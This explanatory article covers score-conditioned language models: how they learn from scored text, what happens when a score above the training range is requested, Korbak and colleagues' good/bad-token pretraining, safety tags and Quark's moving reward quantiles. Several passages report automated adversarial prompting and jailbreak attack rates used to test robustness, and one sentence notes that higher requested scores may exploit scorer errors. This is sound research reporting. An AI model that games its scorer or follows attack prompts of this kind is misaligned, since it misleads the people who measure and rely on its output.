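# Asking score-conditioned language models for higher scores than their training data contains

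## How models learn to follow a score, and what "above training" means

A score-conditioned language model is trained on text labeled with scores for quality or human preference. A user who wants good text puts a high score at the start of the prompt, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed high scores in training. If the best training text scored 9 out of 10, a user can still type 10 or 11. The output might then be better than the best training text, about as good, or worse. The result depends largely on how the developers wrote the score, how many training examples scored near the top, and how the network handles inputs that were absent from training.

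### Training on scored text

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. For a text consisting of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the predictions multiply into a probability for the whole:

p(text) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the texts in the data. The model writes by sampling one token at a time from its predictions. With no score in the prompt, its outputs follow the base distribution, p(text).

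The grades come from a scorer, which can be a human rater but is usually a program, because training data runs to billions of words. One such program is a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a rater has marked the better one. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) gives the usual definition: a reward model assigns a number r(x, y) to response y on prompt x, and a higher number means the raters behind the data would be more likely to prefer that response. For web text, a simpler classifier can be enough. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages, comes with scores from 0 to 5 for educational value. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), the classifier that produced these scores learned from 450,000 samples graded by the language model Llama 3.

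Conditional training puts the score in front of the text and then trains the model in the ordinary way. Three documents from such a corpus might look like this:

```
Score: 1   plants r green cuz of the sun
Score: 3   Plants use sunlight to make their food.
Score: 5   Plants absorb mostly red and blue light, and use the
           energy to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar.
```

The text that is likely to follow a 1 now differs from the text that is likely to follow a 5, so the network can lower its prediction error by using the score. The model can still learn facts and vocabulary from the bad text in its data, but the score separates that text from the kind users will request. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used only two labels, one for good text and one for bad. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*,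 had a language model grade documents from 1 to 5 and put the grade in front of each document in ordinary words, from "low" to "high". They pretrained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with these labels on its mathematics and code documents, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7.

The method has roots in two fields. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on text prefixed with control codes. These codes named the source or task, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum, a web address or translation. Reviews could also include a rating, so a user could request a review with a rating of 4.0, for example. This was an early form of conditioning on a score, though the rating measured the quality of the product rather than the quality of the writing.

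In the same year, the idea appeared in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions. In *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) observed that a mediocre attempt is still a correct example of how to get a mediocre return, which is the total reward of an episode. They trained a network to predict the agent's action from the situation and the return that followed, and then requested high returns. Decision transformers later did the same with the network design that language models use.

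### What the training data fix

Probability theory gives the exact target of conditional training. There are two ways to write the chance that a text and a score occur together:

p(text) · p(score | text) = p(score) · p(text | score)

Dividing by p(score) gives Bayes' rule. For any one requested score, p(score) is a constant, which leaves

p(text | score) ∝ p(text) · p(score | text)

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used this product directly. They steered an already trained language model, p(text), with a small separate classifier that estimated p(score | text). Conditional training instead learns p(text | score) from examples.

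If the scorer always gives the same text the same score, p(score | text) is either 1 or 0. Conditioning on a score then removes texts with other scores from the base distribution and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose three possible answers have base probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and scores 3, 5 and 5. A request for 5 removes the first answer and leaves the other two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The user gets a typical answer among those that score 5. Conditioning doesn't shift probability toward the better of the two, or toward text that has zero probability in the base distribution.

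Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calculated how cautious this is when the score is just success or failure. If an agent chooses evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success makes it choose them with those same probabilities, which raises its success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Russo proved that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. The proof assumes that success has a nonzero chance under the old behaviour, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

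That assumption is the one that an above-range request can break. Let q(text | score) stand for the distribution that the network learns. Its training loss is an average over the scores in the data:

loss = Σₛ p_data(s) · (average of −log q(text | s) over the texts with score s)

The loss weights each score by its frequency in the training data. For a score that occurs often, the loss is lowest when q matches the real distribution of texts with that score. A score that never occurs has p_data(s) = 0, so its term drops out of the sum. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and agree on every request up to 9, yet write entirely different text when asked for a 10.

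In practice, the examples at 8 and 9 do influence the model's output at 10, because the model uses the same weights for every score. But that influence is generalisation, and it depends on the network's design, how the score is fed into it, and earlier training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a return far above the observed ones "an extrapolation request" and adds that the training objective does not constrain the resulting behaviour. Kumar and colleagues had hoped for generalisation to larger returns, but concluded that it might sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

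### Five kinds of request

People use "asking for more than the training data" to describe several situations. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 answers, each given a whole-number score from 0 to 10. The highest score is 9, which three answers got. Another 197 got an 8, and the rest got less.

| Request | Example | Above the training range? | What there is to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common top score | "Top fifth", after the developers sort the answers into five equal bands | No | 200 examples |
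| Sparse score | 9 | No | Three examples, and whatever carries over from the 8s |
| Absent but possible score | 10 | Yes | No examples, though such answers could exist |
| Score beyond the end of the scale | 11 | Yes | No examples, and no answer could ever earn it |
| Never-trained token | A spare vocabulary item that no training text contains | It has no place on the scale | Nothing |

Sorting scores into bands is a common way to avoid having too few examples at the top, but in this corpus the top band is almost all 8s, so requesting that band amounts to requesting an 8. Requesting a 9 aims higher, but only three training answers scored 9, and the model may have learned little more than their wording. If the results are poor, the cause is a shortage of data within the training range, so they aren't evidence for or against extrapolation.

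For a 10, Bayes' rule still defines a target. Perhaps one answer in 10,000 would deserve a 10, and a sample of 1,000 happened to contain none. The distribution p(text | 10) exists, and the open question is whether the network comes near it without an example. (A gap lower down, with 5s and 7s in the data but no 6s, is a gentler case, since there are examples on both sides.)

The scorer never gives any text an 11, so p(11 | text) is zero everywhere and Bayes' rule yields zero divided by zero, which leaves no target for a request for an 11. No answer, however good, can achieve the requested score. The words may still have an effect, because people write "11 out of 10" as exaggerated praise, and a model with ordinary text in its training may treat the phrase as an emphatic 10 or as a joke. Many reward models produce scores with no fixed maximum, so no requested score is strictly off their scale,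 though it may be higher than any real text would reach.

Whether a request uses a never-trained token depends on how developers write the score, not on the score itself, and this case can overlap with one of the others. A request for the absent 10 also uses a never-trained token if every score has its own special token, but not if developers write scores as digits.

### Three ways to encode the score

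A network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its first layer looks up a vector for each token in the input, and training adjusts these vectors along with the network's other weights. How the network represents a score absent from the training data depends on where that score's vector comes from.

The simplest encoding gives each score its own control token, a special vocabulary item with its own learned vector. The network treats these tokens as separate categories, so it can learn that 10 is above 9 only from examples. If a score's token never appears in training, the network can't learn where that score belongs in the order. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, studied such absent tokens in published models. When a model has separate tables of input and output vectors, training changes an absent token's input vector only through weight decay, which shrinks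 weights slightly at every step. The vector either shrinks towards zero or, without weight decay, stays at its small initial value. Using such a token in a prompt can cause garbled output.

Many models use one table for both input and output, and there Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found a different fate: the vectors of unseen tokens collapse into nearly the same vector. They proved that one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

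1 − λη + ηr²p

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, η the step size, r a bound on the length of the network's final internal vector, and p the highest probability that the network still gives to either unseen token on any training example. As the network learns never to produce these tokens, p approaches zero, the factor falls below one, and the two vectors close in on each other. The proof covers plain gradient descent. In experiments the same thing happened with AdamW, the optimiser that developers commonly use, and the 99 spare tokens in Google's Gemma 3 models show it too. If developers had set aside one token for a score of 10 and another for 11, and trained neither, the network could hardly tell them apart.

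Number tokens that occur in ordinary text, such as "10", seem to encode their place among the numbers. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) covers models that have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. A simple decoder recovered the integer from the token's vector with very high accuracy, even for numbers the decoder had not been trained on. The language models themselves had trained on those tokens, so the result is not evidence about blank tokens.

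This is the appeal of the second encoding, which writes the score as text. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes two common ways of splitting numbers into tokens. Some model families use single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Either way, the tokens in "Score: 11" are familiar to the model, and only their combination with a document is new. The same holds for words. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on documents with their web addresses in front. A made-up address, factquizmaster.com, then improved the model's results on common-knowledge questions, presumably because the parts of the address were readable.

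A model that has seen every token in a number may still misread the number. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) reports that small networks trained to decode numbers from the word vectors of the time succeeded within their training range but failed on larger numbers. Today's models are much stronger, but *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still lists comparisons such as 9.11 against 9.9 among the typical errors, and reward models produce decimals like these. Splitting numbers into digits creates another problem, because if the training scores stopped at 9, a request for 10 begins with the same token as a request for 1.

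The third encoding feeds the number itself through a learned layer. *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) multiplies a single learned vector, shared by all numbers, by the value, so 11 gives a vector in the same direction as 10 but one tenth longer. A value that never appeared in training still gets a vector based on learned weights, and a small change in the number makes only a small change in the network's predictions.

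That smoothness helps close to the range, but it does not determine whether the text gets better or worse. The text may improve from 8 to 9 and get worse from 9 to 10 even if the curve is smooth. The advantage that Golkar and colleagues claim on unseen values is also mainly in interpolation. In a temperature forecasting task, their encoding had a mean squared error of 0.0043, nearly the same as the 0.0045 for an encoding with a separate token for every number. Dutulescu and colleagues note that a plain layer applied to the raw number is unstable for large magnitudes, which is another problem far from the range. Decision transformers and reward-conditioned policies take in the return as a number, so experience with them does not automatically transfer to models that read digits or control tokens.

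### Four possible outcomes

A graph can show the requested score on the horizontal axis and the average achieved score, which the scorer gives to the finished outputs, on the vertical axis. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) sketched three such curves for agents in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. In the ideal curve, the achieved return matches the request even beyond the best return in the data. In the second, it rises until the request reaches about that point, then drops steeply. In the third, it rises and then levels off.

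For text, these are better output, degraded output and a plateau at the best level in the data. A fourth possibility is that the unfamiliar score has no effect, and the model writes as if the prompt contained no score. In both this case and a plateau, quality stays flat above the training range, but at different levels. Suppose the average answer in the base distribution scores 5 and a request for 9 gives answers around 8. A request for 11 would then give answers around 8 if quality plateaus, and around 5 if the score has no effect.

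Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the difference between levelling off and dropping to the network's design. If the requested return is a separate token, the attention layers, which weigh the parts of the input against each other, can give an unusual value almost no weight. If the return is joined to the rest of the input, it affects every prediction. Kumar and colleagues deliberately built their network so that it could not ignore the target, and it performed better in their tests as a result. Designers presumably face a trade-off, because a network that can ignore an unusual request has some protection against collapse but cannot follow the request upwards while ignoring it.

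### Requested and achieved scores

The requested score and the achieved score are separate quantities, and either can be above the training range without the other. A very high achieved score is therefore not proof that a model has extrapolated. On a plateau, the achieved score stays within the training range even though the requested score is above it.

A model can also beat its training data by chance, without being asked for a score above the training range. Suppose a model samples from the same distribution that its n training texts came from, and that no two texts get the same score. If it generates m new texts, each of the n + m texts is equally likely to score highest, so the chance that the best one is new is m/(n + m). With 1,000 training texts and 1,000 samples, that chance is one half, even with no score in the prompt. Asking for a top score that is common in the training data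 raises the chance further, because it excludes weak texts, even though the requested score is within the training range.

Progress on other measures is even weaker evidence. The gains that Cui and colleagues report with quality labels are real and sizeable. They took care to isolate the cause by letting the ordinary model use the same prefixes, and they found that their own model without a prefix did about as well as the ordinary one. However, all five labels occur in the training data, and the results are benchmark accuracies, not grades from the scorer. The experiment shows that requests work, but it includes no request or achieved score above the training range.

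Kumar and colleagues plotted target returns against the returns that the agent then obtained, and found them roughly equal in most cases. They drew the targets from a distribution that they kept refitting to the returns collected so far, so the plot is a good check that the agent follows its target but a poor test of how far above the data it can go.

We can test whether requesting a score above the training range has an effect by running the same model on the same prompts, requesting the highest well-covered score in one run and a score above the range in another, and comparing the mean scores over many samples. If a request for 9 gives a mean of 8.1 and a request for 10 also gives 8.1, the model is on a plateau, even if one answer to the second request earns the first 10 ever seen. If the mean rises to 8.6, the higher request had an effect, but the gain could come from exploiting errors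 in the scorer rather than from better text.

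## Pretraining with two preference tokens

The smallest useful score scale has two levels. Korbak and colleagues pretrained language models on text marked as either good or bad, then asked for good text. The method worked well, but users of the resulting model can't ask for anything above the training range.

### One label per sentence

The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Each of the three tasks had an automatic scorer.

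| Task | Training text | Scorer | "Good" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic | Probability of at most 0.00056 |
| Avoid personal information | The same kind of sample | Scrubadub, a program that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details | None found |
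| Follow Python's style guide, PEP8 | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a program that counts style violations | No violations |

All three scorers measure something undesirable, so the score R is the negative of their output. A sentence with a toxicity probability of 0.3 scores −0.3, and the best possible score is 0.

Korbak and colleagues cut each document into sentences, or lines in the case of code, and scored every piece. A piece x with R(x) at or above a threshold t got a "good" token in front of it, and any other piece got a "bad" token. The model then trained on the labelled document with the ordinary loss:

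loss = −log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here cᵢ is the token in front of piece xᵢ. Earlier systems such as CTRL put one code in front of a whole document, but labelling each sentence worked substantially better. Leaving 1% of sentences unlabelled slightly improved general ability.

Since the tokens are part of the text, the model learns to predict them too, and it might write "bad" halfway through a sample and then continue with the kind of text that follows "bad" in the training data. The researchers therefore started each sample with "good" and set the probability of "bad" to zero. On the toxicity and personal information tasks they also blocked further "good" tokens, so the only preference token in each sample was the one at the start.

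They compared this with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same scorers. Filtering discards documents whose average score is too low and repeats the rest until the token budget runs out. Unlikelihood training keeps the low-scoring pieces but lowers the probability of their tokens. Reward-weighted regression gives high-scoring text more weight in the loss. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the score the model predicted.

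### Results and exceptions

The researchers tested each model by drawing 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens and scoring them with the program that had labelled the training data. Mean toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. The worst samples were also less toxic.

The labels had little effect on general ability. After further training, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, and the personal information model averaged 72.5, compared with 72.1 for ordinary pretraining. A second measure was how far a model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, or from those of Codex for code. Conditional training was the only method that no other method beat on both divergence and score in any of the three tasks. Its samples were somewhat less varied than the ordinary model's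 but did not collapse into repetition.

On code, filtering produced fewer style violations than conditional training and was the only method to match ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. But on two of the three tasks, it lost the most general ability of any method, as measured by divergence.

In a test of robustness to hostile prompts, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, wrote openings likely to draw out bad text. The target model continued each opening 512 times, and the openings that produced the worst continuations became examples for the next round. After ten rounds, conditional training had average scores up to ten times better than ordinary pretraining on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was much more robust than conditional training on toxicity but was the least robust method on personal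 information.

No method stopped the attack, and the averages don't show how bad some cases were. The most effective toxicity prompt produced a mean toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the conditional one. For personal information the conditional model did worse, with 0.058 detections per character against 0.036 from the ordinary model. The conditional model's input had the "good" token followed by the hostile prompt. This combination is rare in training because a toxic sentence normally has "bad" in front of it, and some prompts evidently had a stronger effect than the token.

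The timing of the labels also mattered. Korbak and colleagues trained models without labels for the first 50% or 90% of the token budget, then added labels for the rest. The final score for personal information was 0.0013 detections per character with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for only the second half and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. The fully labelled model took ten rounds of attack to reach the level that a model with late labels reached after one.

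Adding the tokens late also caused both scores and general ability to drop noticeably for the first 100 million tokens of further training, even though the researchers had taken the standard precaution of giving the two new tokens starting vectors close to the average of all existing ones. A new control token can therefore do harm before the model has learned to use it, which is a reason to expect little from one that is never trained.

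### Why "good" is the highest request

Asking for "good", like asking for any score, only rules out text with a different label, which here means text that scored below the threshold. Sentences with toxicities of 0.0005 and 0.00001 get the same token, so the model gets no signal that the second is cleaner, and the user can't ask for the cleaner one.

A third token for "excellent" would be untrained. Two "good" tokens in a row would form an unfamiliar sequence that training never linked to a higher score. For personal information and code style, no better score exists because "good" already means zero violations. For toxicity, the only room for improvement is between 0.00056 and zero, since a probability cannot be negative.

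The developers can still make the standard for "good" stricter by raising t. In an invented corpus of 1,000 sentences, 300 have a toxicity of 0.0001, 300 have 0.0004, 250 have 0.001, 100 have 0.01 and 50 have 0.3. The mean toxicity is 0.0164.

| Highest toxicity still called "good" | Sentences labelled "good" | Their mean toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 950 | 0.00147 |
| 0.001 | 850 | 0.00047 |
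| 0.0004 | 600 | 0.00025 |
| 0.0001 | 300 | 0.0001 |

The first step excludes only the 50 worst sentences and lowers mean toxicity by 91%. Each later step lowers it by less and excludes more examples. The threshold in the last row keeps only the cleanest text in the corpus, so no threshold can lower toxicity further. If one sentence were cleaner than all the others, a threshold set at its score would give the model only one example of "good", and the top label would become a sparse score.

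Korbak and colleagues varied the threshold for both conditional training and filtering. With a stricter threshold, filtering discards more text, while conditional training labels more text "bad" but still trains on it. Consistent with this difference, conditional training did best with the strictest possible threshold (zero violations) on two of the three tasks, while filtering needed a looser threshold than conditional training on all three. On toxicity, the best cut-offs were 0.00056 for conditional training and 0.00078 for filtering.

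The two sets of thresholds are not strictly comparable. Korbak (2024) points out in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*, that the thresholds applied to whole documents in filtering and to smaller pieces in conditional training. A long document with one email address fails a zero-violation test, though nearly all of its sentences would pass individually.

The conditional model's mean toxicity of 0.0011 is about twice the highest toxicity that a "good" training sentence could have, so its outputs were on average more toxic than the text it was asked to imitate. The comparison is rough, because the researchers scored each sample as a whole but labelled training text by the sentence, and a few very toxic samples can raise the mean. Still, the average does not suggest that the model produced text less toxic than the least toxic training text.

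Toxicity was also still falling when training ended. We would expect this from a model getting closer to the distribution of "good" text, and the decline could continue for some time without the model surpassing the best of that text. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn to follow a preference label. It provides no evidence for or against extrapolation, because the model was never asked for a score above those in its training data, and its cleanest samples were not compared with the cleanest training sentences. Testing extrapolation would require a scale with more levels, such as reward quantiles or numeric grades.

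### Safety tags since 2023

Google used the same idea in PaLM 2, its 2023 large language model. Korbak and colleagues mention that its developers got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Little else is public. *Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open pretraining corpus, reviewed what developers disclose about their data and found too little detail on PaLM 2's tokens to reproduce the method. Google had named Perspective API as the tool that identified toxic text, but had not given the threshold or the length of text it scored. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) listed "conditional pre-training" among the model's safety measures without describing it. Neither disclosure mentions how many levels the labels had or any request for a level absent from the training data.

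Academic groups have published more, mostly about labels for harmful text. None of the four studies below tests requests for a level that was missing from training, and most use labels without levels.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 but trained its 1.7-billion-parameter model with a single tag meaning "potentially unsafe". It inserted the tag at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of the length, and never in safe ones. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

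The tag serves more to detect unsafe text than to instruct the model. While the model writes, a search procedure keeps several candidate continuations and checks how likely the tag is to come next after each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and chooses among the rest by ordinary likelihood. The procedure selects for relative safety, since it only compares candidates the model has already proposed, and it has no setting that corresponds to text safer than any in training.

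Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. A model pretrained on raw data complied with 38.8% of the requests. Rewriting harmful pages, adding refusals and adding moral education lowered the rate to 20.0%, and the tag with its search procedure lowered it to about 8%. Introducing the tag only in fine-tuning, after standard pretraining, gave a rate of about 30%. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding about late labels, although the rewritten data may account for part of the gap between 8% and 30%.

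Leaving out harmful text and training on only the safest pages raised the rate to 43.8%, above the rate for the raw data. This is probably because the model had never been trained on the kind of text it was supposed to refuse. The result is a reason to keep labeled low-scoring text in the training data of score-conditioned models, even if no user will ever request such text.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, asked how early such a tag has to appear. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and rewritten data at the start, after 20%, after 60%, or never, with only safe text before that point. Steering by the tag generally worked best when the tag was there from the start. A simple classifier could also separate safe from unsafe text most cleanly using those models' internal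 activity. With ordinary sampling, which ignores the tag, starting at 20% or 60% tended to give the safest models. A later start also did better against optimised attack strings, even with the tag-based search. Models with an earlier start also saw more of the safety data, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate, but the results did not simply improve with quantity.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) replaced the label with a comment. It used the same 0-to-5 harm scale to select documents scoring 3 or more, and added a random sample of harmless ones. Each document had a first-person reflection inserted into it, averaging 53 tokens, that evaluated the preceding text against a written list of values. A special token marked the change of speaker and later introduced the assistant's answers in chat, so it indicates who is speaking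 rather than how good the text is. The harm score was used only to choose which documents got a reflection, so a user cannot ask the model for a particular score.

Their largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Adding reflections throughout pretraining led to better choices in moral dilemmas than adding them only at the end, and the gap grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in the larger one. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, adding reflections at the end was enough. So the advantage of early labels seems to depend on what developers want the labels to change.

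The most direct extension of the two-token method comes from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, who went from one good-or-bad label to 844 features of meaning. Another model's internal activity supplied the features, and each can be on, off or unspecified for the next stretch of text. They also addressed the weakness that hostile prompts had exposed. Without a label, a model has to infer the kind of text it is writing from the context:

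p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Whoever writes the context therefore influences the model's estimate of f, the kind of text. Supplying f as an input removes the need for that estimate. In the two-token method, however, the label is in the same stream as the prompt. Castillo and colleagues gave the features a separate encoder, which the network uses when processing the text but which the text cannot alter.

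Their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its steering effect when an automated attacker appended text designed to cancel it. Two comparable open models steered by an ordinary prompt kept 26% and 19%. A smaller model also held up better than a decoder-only model of nearly the same size trained on the same data, which makes it more likely that the design was responsible, not just the data. The protection failed against attackers who could directly change the network's internal activations. Labelling enough text to avoid repeating any would have taken about half as much computation as pretraining, whereas Korbak and colleagues had judged that scoring took little computation compared with pretraining.

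The model's steering strength controls how it blends the features it predicts for its next passage with those the user wants. Raising it moves the signal towards the user's target but not past it. The target may combine features in a way that no training passage did, but each feature can only take a setting that occurred in training, and the strongest setting is "on".

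## Quark: reward quantiles that move as the model improves

The two-token method fixes the standard for "good" before training starts. Quark, a fine-tuning method, sets the standard by rank, giving its top label to, for example, the best fifth of the text collected so far. As the model improves, so does the best fifth, and a request for the top label comes to mean better text. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used the method to make GPT-2 less toxic, change the sentiment of its text and stop it repeating itself.

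### The training loop

Quark needs a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a scorer. The main experiment used GPT-2 Large, 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to draw out toxic text, and Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier. Lu and colleagues turned the classifier's output round, so that 1 means non-toxic and 0 means toxic. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model writes a continuation of each prompt, the scorer grades it, and the result goes into a pool.
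2. A program sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into K equal groups, called quantiles. Each quantile has its own control token, from r₁ for the lowest scores to r_K for the highest.
3. The model trains on text from all the quantiles, with the matching token in front of each prompt.
4. The model writes new continuations with r_K in front of every prompt. The scorer grades them, they join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

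The toxicity experiment used five quantiles and sampled new text 16 times over 8,000 training steps. Old text stays in the pool, but the program sorts everything again after each batch, so a text can lose the top token when better texts arrive. Users of the finished model put r_K in front of their prompts.

The training loss for a continuation y of prompt x, with T tokens and a place in quantile k, is

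loss = −log p(y | x, r_k) + β · (KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T)

KLₜ = Σ_w p₀(w) · log( p₀(w) / p(w) )

The first term is ordinary conditional training. In the second, p₀(w) and p(w) are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to each possible token w at position t. This KL penalty is zero when the two predictions match and grows when the new model gives little probability to tokens that the original model was likely to produce. It keeps the new model's writing close to the original's, which makes it harder to get a high score with gibberish. The penalty's weight, β, was 0.05.

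### Two rounds with numbers

Suppose the first pool has ten texts and K is 5. The model trains on them, then writes ten more conditioned on r₅. The table shows the scores assigned to each token after each batch.

| Token | First pool (10 texts) | Second pool (20 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| r₅ | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 |
| r₄ | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 |
| r₃ | 0.50, 0.55 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80 |
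| r₂ | 0.35, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 |
| r₁ | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40 |

The ten new texts average 0.84, close to the 0.85 average of the two r₅ texts that the model learned from. Three score above 0.90, the best score in the first pool. The model can do this without extrapolating because the top quantile has a lower limit of 0.80 but no upper limit, and the base distribution contains better text than the ten samples in that pool.

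After the second sorting, the r₅ texts average 0.92 and the text that scored 0.80 has dropped to r₃. If the model learns the new meaning of r₅ well, a typical output will now beat everything in the first pool. The requested score was inside the training range at every step, and the range moved. (Online decision transformers raise a numeric target in a similar way.)

We can also calculate how fast the selection tightens, assuming the model reproduces each quantile exactly, every batch is the same size and there is no KL penalty. After the first round, r₅ stands for the best 20% of the base distribution. Half of the second pool comes from the base distribution and half from that best 20%, so text from the best 20% is three times as common in the pool as in the base distribution. The top fifth of the pool then corresponds to the best 6.7% of the base distribution. Two more rounds narrow this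 to 2.9% and then 1.4%, all of it text that the original model could have written, though rarely.

The real tokens shifted in this way. Lu and colleagues found that the toxicity of text generated under every token, including the worst, fell during training. At any given point, text generated under each better token was also less toxic than text generated under the one below it, so the model had learned the order.

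### Results against PPO and other methods

For the main test, each model wrote 25 continuations of each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Lu and colleagues took the highest toxicity among each prompt's 25 continuations and averaged it over the prompts. They also counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is how badly a larger model (GPT-2 XL) predicts the text, so lower is better.

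| Method | Mean maximum toxicity | Chance of a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| DAPT: more pretraining on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| GeDi: steering with a second model | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| DExperts: steering with a "good" and a "bad" model | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 0.035 | 12.47 |

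Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the expected score directly, without conditioning on a requested score. Quark reduced toxicity slightly more than PPO and stayed more fluent. On fiction prompts, which neither method had trained on, the toxicity gap was wider, with Quark at 0.193 and PPO at 0.234.

Human raters were less decisive, judging Quark's text less toxic than unchanged GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. On the kind of prompt used in training, they judged Quark less toxic than PPO in 12% of comparisons and more toxic in another 12%. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than all the baselines, but in their results Quark tied with PPO and DAPT on those prompts. Raters did find it less toxic than both on fiction prompts.

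Lu and colleagues reported no error bars for the automatic results because they lacked the resources for enough repeated runs. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) give some independent support for the ranking in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, where they measured 0.237 for Quark and 0.288 for PPO. But the absolute scores are not stable. The released Quark model scored 0.148 instead of 0.196 when Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) tested it on a newer version of Perspective API in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, a difference more than twice Quark's lead over PPO in Lu and colleagues' results.

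Quark again did slightly better than PPO on sentiment. Given negative prompts and a request for positive text, it wrote positive continuations 46.6% of the time, against 43.1% for PPO and 0% for unchanged GPT-2. It was less effective at reducing repetition than unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens. With eight quantiles, Quark raised a measure of varied wording from 0.04 to 0.35, while unlikelihood training raised it to 0.61. Combining the two raised it to 0.67, and human raters preferred the combination to either method alone.

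None of these results shows Quark achieving a score above the range of the first pool. Lu and colleagues report averages, not the best score in that pool. With 85,000 prompts, the unchanged GPT-2 almost certainly wrote many continuations with toxicity close to zero. The results do show that Quark made such continuations typical.

### Which parts of the loop matter

Lu and colleagues ran ablations on the validation prompts, changing one part of the method at a time. These results come closest to showing how much the moving quantiles add. Diversity is measured as the number of distinct three-token sequences relative to text length.

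| New text comes from | Model trains on | Mean maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, best token | All quantiles | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.83 |
| Current model, random tokens | All quantiles | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.84 |
| Original model | All quantiles | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.80 |
| Current model, best token | Best quantile only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.66 |
| Current model, no tokens | Best quantile only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.77 |

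When all new text comes from the original model, the pool grows but its quality stays the same, so r₅ still refers to the same reward range. Asking for r₅ still lowered toxicity to 0.291, from about 0.53 for unchanged GPT-2 (measured on the test prompts, so the comparison is rough). Letting the pool improve lowered it further, to 0.194. By this estimate, conditioning on a fixed range accounts for a little over two thirds of the total reduction, and the moving range accounts for the rest.

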